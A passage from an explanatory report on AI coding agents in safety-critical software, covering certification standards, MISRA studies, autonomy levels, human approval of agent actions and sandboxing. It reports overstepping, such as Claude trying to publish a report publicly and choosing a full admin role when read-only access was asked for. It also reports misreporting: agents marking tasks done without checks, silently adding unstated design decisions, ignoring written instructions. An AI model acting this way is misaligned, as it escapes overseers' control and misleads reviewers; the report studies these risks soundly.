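Language models also make design decisions that the written requirements don't cover. The engine-speed function is required to check the range, but the requirement doesn't specify what should happen at 6,200 revolutions per minute. In AUMOVIO's example, the code reports an error and stops. A model might instead replace the reading with 6,000 and carry on, so the rest of the car's software would receive no sign that anything was wrong. DO-178C calls this kind of addition a derived requirement, and the developer must pass it on to the people who assess the whole system's safety. An AI can add one without mentioning it, and an engineer who reads the code quickly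 may mistake it for an ordinary programming detail.

A model may write different code each time it receives the same request, so a good result in one trial doesn't guarantee the next. This matters a great deal for qualifying the model, but not for checking its work, since the company can save the code it has checked. Some models can run with settings that make their output repeatable, but Tan notes that repeatable output isn't necessarily valid, because a tool can produce the same wrong answer every time.

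Model updates are a bigger obstacle. EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis whenever a qualified tool changes. *ESBMC* warns that a research tool in active development may need a new qualification for each release that changes its capabilities. New language models come out every few months, and a supplier may withdraw the old ones. A company could avoid this by running its own copy of an open model. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) chose a small model that could run locally to generate cruise control software, though their reason was to protect confidential data. A company that kept the same copy for years would miss out on improvements in newer models.

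Traceability is the easiest problem to fix. Seres argues that a company needs a record of everything an AI has produced and whether a person has reviewed it. Otherwise, it can't show that it checked the unqualified tool's work. Zinovyeva and colleagues went further with a system that looks up the full text of each requirement cited by number in AUMOVIO's code comments and adds it to the AI's instructions. But if an AI adds the requirement number, the comment shows only what the code was meant to do, and someone still has to confirm that the code does it.

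### How well AI follows the coding rules

Many companies use the MISRA rules, which originated in the car industry, to keep C and C++ code predictable. Umer (2025) compared five AI tools in an early study, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, and found that none produced fully MISRA-compliant C++ on the first attempt.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a student report from Middle East Technical University, Öztop (2026) describes a similar test for C, run in December 2025. Six AI tools did two tasks three times each, producing 36 files. The instructions for both tasks required code with no MISRA violations. One task was CRC16, which is related to the pump's checksum but stronger, and would detect two neighbouring bytes that had swapped places. The other was COBS, which removes zero bytes from a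 message so that a zero can mark its end. COBS is harder because the program must carefully track positions in memory.

| Tool | Average violations, CRC16 | Average violations, COBS | COBS programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
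| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |

On the harder task, Claude broke the fewest coding rules but wrote the fewest working programs. Öztop suggests that it may have focused on the rules at the expense of the logic. With three attempts per tool, the difference could easily be due to chance, and all these models are now about a year old. But the results show that code can follow nearly all the rules and still give wrong answers.

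The number of violations is also a poor measure of danger. About half of the violations on the COBS task were of one advisory rule, that a function should have only one exit point. Many programmers deliberately break that rule to handle errors early. Only three violations involved calculations that could point to an invalid place in memory, a much more serious fault. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote decoders when the task asked only for an encoder. A hobbyist might welcome the extra code, but DO-178C requires code to trace back to a requirement, and the decoders would have none.

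Zinovyeva and colleagues found another weakness in rule checking. They compared AI-written code with 822 functions from AUMOVIO's existing products, using simple pattern checks inspired by MISRA and another car-industry standard. The AI, which had been given the same rules in its instructions, produced C code with fewer violations than the engineers' code. The researchers attributed this to how the checks score code, not to better quality.

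In a two-week trial with nine AUMOVIO developers, the most-used feature was a separate command for checking code, which developers also ran on code they had written themselves. The researchers made it separate because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". Developers therefore control when the check runs, but it isn't fully independent, because it uses the same rules that guide the AI when it writes code.

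### Testing AI-written driving functions

Simulators can test how code behaves as well as how it looks. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, compared six models on four safety-related driving tasks. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) describes the approach, in which automated simulations give a quick first assessment of functions such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance from the one in front. Nouri and colleagues also listed the models' most common faults so that human reviewers would know what to look for.

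The simulations are meant as a sanity check that reduces the reviewers' work, which is a reasonable use. Reviewers needn't read code that makes a simulated car hit the one in front, but code that passes has been tested only on the scenarios that someone thought to include. According to *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), the models other than GPT-4 had between 7 and 34 billion parameters. These are small models, so the catalogue of faults may describe today's models poorly.

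Kirchner and Knoll built a similar pipeline for adaptive cruise control. The code has to compile and pass style checks and unit tests before it reaches the simulator, and the model tries again after each failure. The model isn't given the details of failed unit tests, so it can't simply write code to fit them. Kirchner and Knoll call code that passes every stage a "safe state", but this overstates the result, because passing shows only that the code met the requirements defined in advance.

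### Two proposals for safety-critical work

The most ambitious plan is *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* by Oscar Slotosch (2025), a co-founder of Validas. Slotosch proposes that AI should design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews under ISO 26262. Conventional tools would check the results with measures such as test coverage and static analysis, which looks for faults without running the code. Slotosch expects the process to need minimal human intervention, but acknowledges that the idea is mainly theoretical and that nobody has much practical experience with it.

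The plan applies the logic of tool confidence levels sensibly, because conventional checkers are much easier to qualify than language models. Its weakness is that those checkers can miss some errors. In Öztop's experiment, a low violation count didn't mean that the program worked, and Seres's test that can never fail would still count towards coverage. Neither measure would reveal a wrong requirement. People would still have to check the requirements and expected test results, which is a substantial part of the work.

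Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering association SAE, give less weight to full automation. They classify uses of language models by how autonomously the model works, how much impact its output has, and how easily people can observe what it produces. The last two criteria resemble ISO 26262's tool impact and error detection. They add autonomy, which makes sense for agents because agents can do harm while they work as well as through the code they produce. Thomas and Wagner see substantial benefits in language models but consider them a significant source of risk without safeguards. They warn against both rejecting the tools without good reason and relying on them too much.

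### What regulators and standards bodies have said

In September 2026, EASA (2026) set out its position on AI tools for a conference of aviation regulators. If an organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If it relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is essentially the DO-178C rule, extended to AI tools in general. It lets companies use AI to write code, but offers no easier way to qualify a model whose output isn't verified.

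The US regulator, the FAA, took a similar position in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. It wants the industry to introduce AI within the existing safety system and to treat AI as a tool, not a human. For coding agents, that means a person has to answer for the result, and a company can't give an AI the role of a responsible engineer.

More specific rules are coming. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, reported in June that the draft standard ISO 22440 had an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An aviation standard, ED-324, was due by the end of 2026, but Tan describes it as covering machine learning built into products, which is a different problem from AI that writes ordinary code.

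Some specialists doubt that AI-written code can meet today's standards. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) gave "no" as the quick answer for IEC 61508 (a general industrial safety standard), DO-178C and ISO 26262. Ladkin pointed out that the software part of IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements and that nobody would believe an AI-generated statement that all of them had been met. This is a strong argument against letting an AI certify its own work, but a much weaker one against a company whose engineers verify AI-written code and produce the evidence themselves, which EASA appears willing to accept.

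### Are the existing standards enough?

One view is that the standards need little change because they judge the output, whoever or whatever produced it. Tan argues that acceptance should rest on evidence about each piece of work, and tried this on 17 steps in the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and Tan accepted it after it passed 23 automatic checks. Some of the calculated stresses looked safe, but an engineer had to judge them because the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough fell short of a limit fixed in advance. The same rules worked for AI-written and conventionally produced results, though this was one author's small demonstration.

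The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) supports this view in part. Its committee expected its general advice on assurance to remain valid as AI improves, including its advice to prefer automatically verified evidence to documents vetted by hand. The car industry has also used code generators since the late 1980s, so code not written by people isn't new.

The opposing view is that the standards rest on an unstated assumption that a human writes the code. Older code generators are only a partial counterexample, because a person makes the design decisions in a precise model and the generator translates it by fixed rules. A human programmer who finds a gap in a requirement can ask about it and later explain their choice. An AI often fills the gap without comment, and any explanation it gives afterwards may not be the real reason.

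DO-178C also requires some checks to be independent, which Rapita Systems describes as verification by individuals who didn't develop the software. That rule makes sense for two people with different training and habits, but it doesn't settle whether two sessions of the same model are independent, or two models that tend to make the same mistakes. Human review may not be reliable either, since Tan cites research showing that training alone doesn't prevent automation bias. A company could formally meet a review objective while its engineers approved far more AI-written code than they could read properly.

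The first view is mostly right about closed tasks. It matters little that an AI wrote the code for the dose converter if the pump maker has a detailed design for it and people other than the code's author check the code against correct answers from a pharmacist. The standards are weaker where the evidence depends on how the author behaves. Companies can fix much of this without waiting for new rules. They can require the AI to list every decision the requirements didn't settle, refuse to count a second model as an independent reviewer, and plant known faults to find out how many their reviewers still catch. The AI's list will probably be incomplete, so engineers also need to look for decisions it left out.

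## How much autonomy should an AI have over each kind of task?

Safety standards govern what must happen before a company relies on an AI's output, but they don't specify how much the AI may do before a person gets involved. An agent can work for hours or change live systems in that time. Engineers faced the same question with autopilots and power stations long before coding agents existed.

### Scales of autonomy

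In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the first level, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to object before going ahead. At the tenth, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An agent at the pump maker could collect and sort alarm records from hospitals without help and recommend how often an alarm should repeat, while only an engineer could change the setting. Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design mainly by how it would affect the people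 working with it, since automation changes their job as well as taking over part of it. They also considered the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by the role of the person using the agent.

| Level | Person's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
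| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the person can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, but asks for the person's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The person can watch the agent or switch it off, but can't redirect it |

Capability and autonomy are separate on this scale. A developer can give the same model and tools any of the five levels, so a very capable agent may have to ask before every action, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what an agent has the means to do. An agent that runs all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy, even if it can only use a calculator.

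Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if its user can approve its actions with a click. The scale covers only what happens while the agent works, so the firm also has to choose the agent's permissions and the checks on its output.

### What should set the level?

One way to decide how much autonomy an AI should have is by the type of task. Microsoft lists renewing security certificates, monitoring streams of data and writing release notes among the routine jobs that technical teams now trust agents to handle on their own. Task type is a reasonable shortcut because routine jobs are often easy to specify and check, but failing to renew a certificate can still take a company's website offline.

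*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest starting with the simplest solution and keeping agents for genuinely open-ended tasks. An agent that can revise its plan is useful when nobody can list the steps in advance, whereas a closed task may need only a single request to a model. This advice is compatible with trusting AI less on open-ended tasks, because it concerns when to use an agent and doesn't imply that anyone should accept the agent's answer without checking it.

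Arora and colleagues would require a team to justify an agent before building it. The team must consider whether the steps are unpredictable, the information is messy, and the work involves several systems. It must also show that someone can judge progress, that the team can limit the harm, and that an agent would beat a simpler method by an amount set in advance. For an agent that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital, their example target is 20% less delay over 90 patients. They reject an agent for routine code review because a model with a good prompt could do the job.

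A second group of arguments concerns the consequences of an error. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work and level 4 ideal for jobs with many low-stakes decisions. Arora and colleagues go further and would rule out an agent wherever its actions are irreversible or high-stakes, even if the task otherwise suits one. Yet they approve the hospital agent, whose mistakes could injure patients, because it cannot finalize a discharge without a clinician's approval.

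Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, instead propose that an agent should gain more autonomy by meeting set standards on a particular class of task, and lose it if its results get worse. This has the advantage of using evidence about the agent itself, but a good record on log scripts does little to predict how well an agent will design an alarm.

A fourth factor is whether people can catch errors in time. Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action to oversee an agent effectively, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This approach works for a bad edit to a private copy of the code, but not for a command that destroys a hospital's only records in a second, because no one can intervene that quickly.

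A firm can use all four without contradiction. The consequences of an error should determine what the agent may access and how strong the checks must be. How quickly and reliably someone can catch an error should determine how long the agent works between checks. The type of task gives a first guess at these limits until the agent has a record, which can then justify loosening or tightening them.

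### Authority for each action

A single task can contain very different actions. Suppose the pump maker asks an agent to fix a rounding fault in the dose converter. Finishing the job requires reading the code, editing it, merging the change into the shared version and loading the new software onto pumps.

| Action | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|
| Read the code | Nothing to undo, unless the agent passes on something secret |
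| Edit an isolated copy | Delete the copy |
| Merge the change | Reverse it, and repair any work that other engineers have built on it |
| Load it onto pumps | Update every pump again, but patients may already have received wrong doses |

It is better for the firm to set the agent's autonomy for each action than for the whole task, because a single level would either interrupt harmless reading or allow an unapproved release. Arora and colleagues sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. Their hospital agent can read a patient's chart and compare lists of medicines on its own. It can draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it can never sign a discharge order, send instructions to a patient, or change a standing prescription.

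The same kind of action may need different tiers depending on its target. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, while uploading it to a public site can leak it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. In another session, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control.

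Actions that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination, such as reading confidential files and then sending data to a website. Arora and colleagues would therefore restrict sequences of actions as well as individual tools. They also want teams to specify when an agent must stop, including a maximum number of attempts, because without a limit it may keep trying long after it should have asked for help.

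Their proposed scheme draws on advice from two experienced practitioners, but they haven't tested it on a working system. It would take some effort to maintain, since every new tool needs a tier. But the basic idea requires little evidence, because a firm can already see which of its actions are hard to undo.

### How people supervise agents now

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users approved 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a separate automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones.

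Most permission requests are for harmless commands, so a 97% approval rate isn't necessarily a problem. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

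Having a person approve whatever the automated check allowed would have stopped very few more dangerous commands. Auto mode let through 116 of them, and the testers refused only six of those. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was testing a feature of its own product. Engineers would probably take more care with their employer's live database. But the study is good evidence that a long series of routine approvals is a weak safeguard. The automated check missed one dangerous command in nine, so it isn't strong enough to rely on alone either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They will presumably do this better if they haven't already had to approve many routine requests.

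Users objected much more readily to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. They may often have been stating a preference rather than catching a mistake, but they were evidently reading the plans. A firm would probably do better to ask users for a careful decision on the plan and another before release than to ask them to approve every command.

Other data suggests that people still limit agents' freedom in most cases. In a study of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest ones (87%). A cautious firm would want the opposite, although approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them.

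Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The wider comparison is less convincing because it relies partly on METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time, and people may be right to give a model less autonomy than that.

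Agents are also moving into riskier work. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring or monitoring software rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code took more actions per instruction for people who seemed to know their subject well, about 12 in a typical expert session and five in a novice one. Giving it more autonomy with experts makes sense if they give better instructions and notice more mistakes, but the study can't show whether experts gave it that autonomy deliberately.

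Surveys also show that developers are using AI more but remain cautious. According to The Decoder, 76% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey didn't plan to use AI for deployment or monitoring. In August 2026, Daws reported in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that agents ranked among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that manual checks still controlled what reached production. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 44% strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% a year earlier.

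The poll gives little evidence that industries adjust their use of agents to the harm an error could do. Daily use was 55% in financial technology, 36% in healthcare and 17% in energy. But Stack Overflow didn't publish what the agents in each industry could access, and a hospital's software team might use one every day only for low-risk tasks such as sorting files.

### Can an agent earn its autonomy?

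Khan and K S propose five levels of autonomy, based on what the agent may do. At level 0 it only suggests code, and at level 1 it edits files with a person's approval. At level 2 it can finish an edit without approval at each step. At level 3 several agents can build on each other's work, and at level 4 an agent can merge and deploy changes. An agent needs specific evidence for each promotion, and it automatically loses a level if, for example, a model update makes it check its work less often.

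Khan and K S examined 45 real coding sessions from one author's computer to see how much evidence agents currently produce. They estimated that 23.4% of the exchanges in which an agent changed code ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval: 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, but 57.8% of these had no check between the edit and when the agent marked them complete.

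The proposed standard for level 3 is that at least 95% of completed items are verified, compared with 42% in these sessions. Even that would be lenient, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether the code passed. On the other hand, it can't detect tests the developer ran outside the agent. The data comes from one developer using one product, and nobody has tried the levels yet.

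A system like this should work well for small, frequent jobs. If an agent writes hundreds of log scripts a year, the pump maker will soon know how often the scripts are wrong. But the firm might design an alarm system only once in several years, too rarely to build up a record. The required score must also depend on how much harm an error could do. Leaving one log script in twenty unchecked would hardly matter, but the firm can't accept that for changes to the dose converter.

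*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a prototype that learns from the developer instead. It scores every proposed action on 13 properties, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. High-scoring actions go ahead, middling ones go ahead but appear in a summary, and low-scoring ones wait for approval. Hedwig updates its scoring after every decision. Developers can also set fixed rules, such as never editing a certain folder, which the program enforces regardless of the model's output.

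This design responds to a survey of 21 software engineers, of whom 11 wanted an agent to check in at key milestones and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Shukla and colleagues then ran a small test with 11 edits to a simple program and two invented developers. Another AI model judged that the cautious developer would have wanted to see four of the edits. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences in an instruction file, asked about only two, and it made two changes despite explicit instructions in the file to ask about them.

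For the permissive developer, who wanted no interruptions, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test used invented developers instead of real users and ran each condition only once. Hedwig also had an advantage because it started with 20 earlier decisions from each developer. In the published weights, as the paper defines them, the cautious developer's history made a risky type of change count slightly more in favour of automatic approval, so either the definition or the learning must be wrong. The most useful result may be that Claude Code failed to follow its written instructions, since many teams rely on files of such instructions to control their agents.

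Learning from approvals also has a more basic weakness, because people often approve things they haven't read. If a developer accepts nearly every request, including most of the dangerous ones, an agent like Hedwig could treat this as a sign of trust and stop asking. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether a change can be undone. Hedwig could work well for avoiding annoying questions about formatting, but a team shouldn't let it decide which actions are safe.

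### Reducing the damage an agent can do

A firm can often permit more autonomy if it makes mistakes less harmful. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can't affect anything outside. Feng and colleagues suggest that even level 5 may be justifiable in a sandbox. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox takes a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure it for every new capability. A team that finds this too much trouble may be tempted to switch the sandbox off.

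Limited permissions offer similar protection when an agent needs access to a real system. The pump maker could give an agent a password that expires after an hour and lets it read delivery records but not delete them. The agent then can't delete the records even if it misunderstands its instructions, and the firm doesn't have to rely on someone noticing the wrong command among dozens of harmless ones.

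These measures limit harm from the agent's own actions, but not from errors in the product it delivers. A staged release can limit some of the harm from those errors. Suppose new software wrongly stops one infusion in every thousand. With 10,000 pumps that each deliver ten infusions a week, it would cause about 100 stoppages in the first week. If the firm starts with 100 pumps, it should expect one stoppage that week, and has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If it sees one, it can restore the old software before the fault reaches the other 9,900 pumps.

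A staged release works only if people notice the fault and the first few failures are tolerable. People will notice a pump that stops, but they may not notice a moderately wrong dose until it injures someone. The firm therefore shouldn't rely on a staged release to find dosing faults that tests could have found. For the hospital dashboard, however, a limited release with a quick way to restore the previous version might justify letting an agent make small changes without waiting for approval.

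### An allocation for the infusion pump

The pump maker can now choose an arrangement for each of its four jobs. This table uses Feng and colleagues' levels, which apply only while the agent is working. In every case, someone other than the agent decides what happens to the result.

| Job | Level | What the agent can access | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log script | 5, observer | A copy of the logs and an empty folder | A glance at the sorted list |
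| Dashboard prototype | 3, consultant | Invented data on one laptop | The product manager tries it |
| Dose converter | 4, approver | An isolated copy of the code, but not the hidden tests | Automated comparison with correct answers, independent review and an engineer's approval |
| Alarm design | 1, operator | Requirements and past alarm records to read, and a simulator to run | Hazard analysis and trials with nurses |

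The log script needs no supervision because the agent can't damage anything that matters. If the agent got the order wrong in half its attempts, the firm might stop using it because it wasted time, but would still not need to supervise it. The agent would need supervision if someone wanted it to tidy the server holding the only record of past infusions. The firm should then make a backup that the agent can't reach and have a person approve any deletion.

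The dashboard has a lower autonomy level than the script because the product manager doesn't yet know what the dashboard should show, not because of safety. The agent therefore has to ask for opinions as it goes. If the manager accepted most first versions without changes, the agent could move to level 4 and ask less often. Before the firm connected the dashboard to real pumps or a nurse began to rely on it, the prototype would need the same scrutiny as any other medical software.

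The agent gets more autonomy while working on the dose converter than on a harmless prototype, because the converter has a detailed specification and the agent can test its work thousands of times without interrupting anyone. It should stop to ask only if it finds a gap in the specification, such as what to do when the patient's weight is missing. It can't edit the official tests, merge its own code or load anything onto a pump, and the firm places very little trust in the result until the checks are complete.

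A computer-checked proof that the converter matches its formula could replace some of the line-by-line reading. If the agent filled a gap in the specification without mentioning it, the firm should move the agent to level 3 and require it to discuss its plan first. If a dangerous fault got through every check, the firm would also need better checks, since watching the agent more closely might not have exposed the fault. A good record would not justify letting the agent release the software by itself, because getting a person's approval is a very small burden compared with the harm from an overdose.

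Engineers and clinicians should make the decisions about the alarms themselves. The agent can look for conflicts between rules, suggest situations that nobody has considered and run them in the simulator. Once the team has agreed on a precise rule, such as never silencing a warning that the pump has stopped, coding and testing it becomes much more like the dose converter task. The agent can then work on that piece at level 4, but the team still has to test how the pieces work together.

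Before giving the agent more autonomy over the design itself, the firm would need evidence that the agent has good judgement. It could give the agent and some experienced designers the same problems from past projects, then ask nurses and engineers to compare the results without knowing who produced them. It could also hide a few dangerous conflicts in the requirements and count how many the agent and the designers each find. If the agent did as well as the designers on a wide range of problems, it could move to level 2 and draft whole sections. The firm would still need to run the trials with nurses, as it would for a human designer's work.

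### When the models improve

Any allocation like this one could soon be out of date. Models have improved so quickly that a rule from last year may guard against mistakes they no longer make, and keeping it would waste engineers' time.

A better model makes errors less likely but no less harmful. A patient who receives twice the right dose suffers the same injury whether the chance of the error was one in a hundred or one in a million. This is a good reason to keep the limits that depend on impact, such as the rule that no agent may load software onto a pump. But where an error would cost only money, the firm can save money by dropping checks as errors become rarer.

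In the earlier example of a production configuration, a second engineer's review was worthwhile as long as the agent's error rate stayed above about 0.3%. If the rate started at 1% and halved every six months, the review would no longer be worthwhile after about eleven months. The firm might then rely on automated tests and a quick way to restore the old settings.

Better models can also increase the harm indirectly. A firm that sees fewer mistakes may give its agents larger jobs and wider access, so a rare error could affect far more. A more capable agent may also find ways around restrictions that stopped an older one. Reviewers who almost never find a fault may come to expect fewer and pay less attention.

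A firm can decide in advance what evidence would change each task's level of autonomy, and repeat the relevant tests whenever the model changes. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the model, its tools or its surroundings could invalidate the certificate, though renewal would be quicker after a small update. Arora and colleagues would test whether the new model still stays within its authority and asks for help at the right times, as well as whether its answers are accurate.

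The amount of retesting can vary with the job. For the log script, the pump maker can try the new model and check the result. Before using the model on the dose converter, the firm should also test it in a sandbox, with a faulty specification and unblocked access to a simulated pump, to see whether it reports the fault and leaves the pump alone. Even if the model passes, it should not have access to real pumps, because a few successful trials can't show that it will behave the same way every time.
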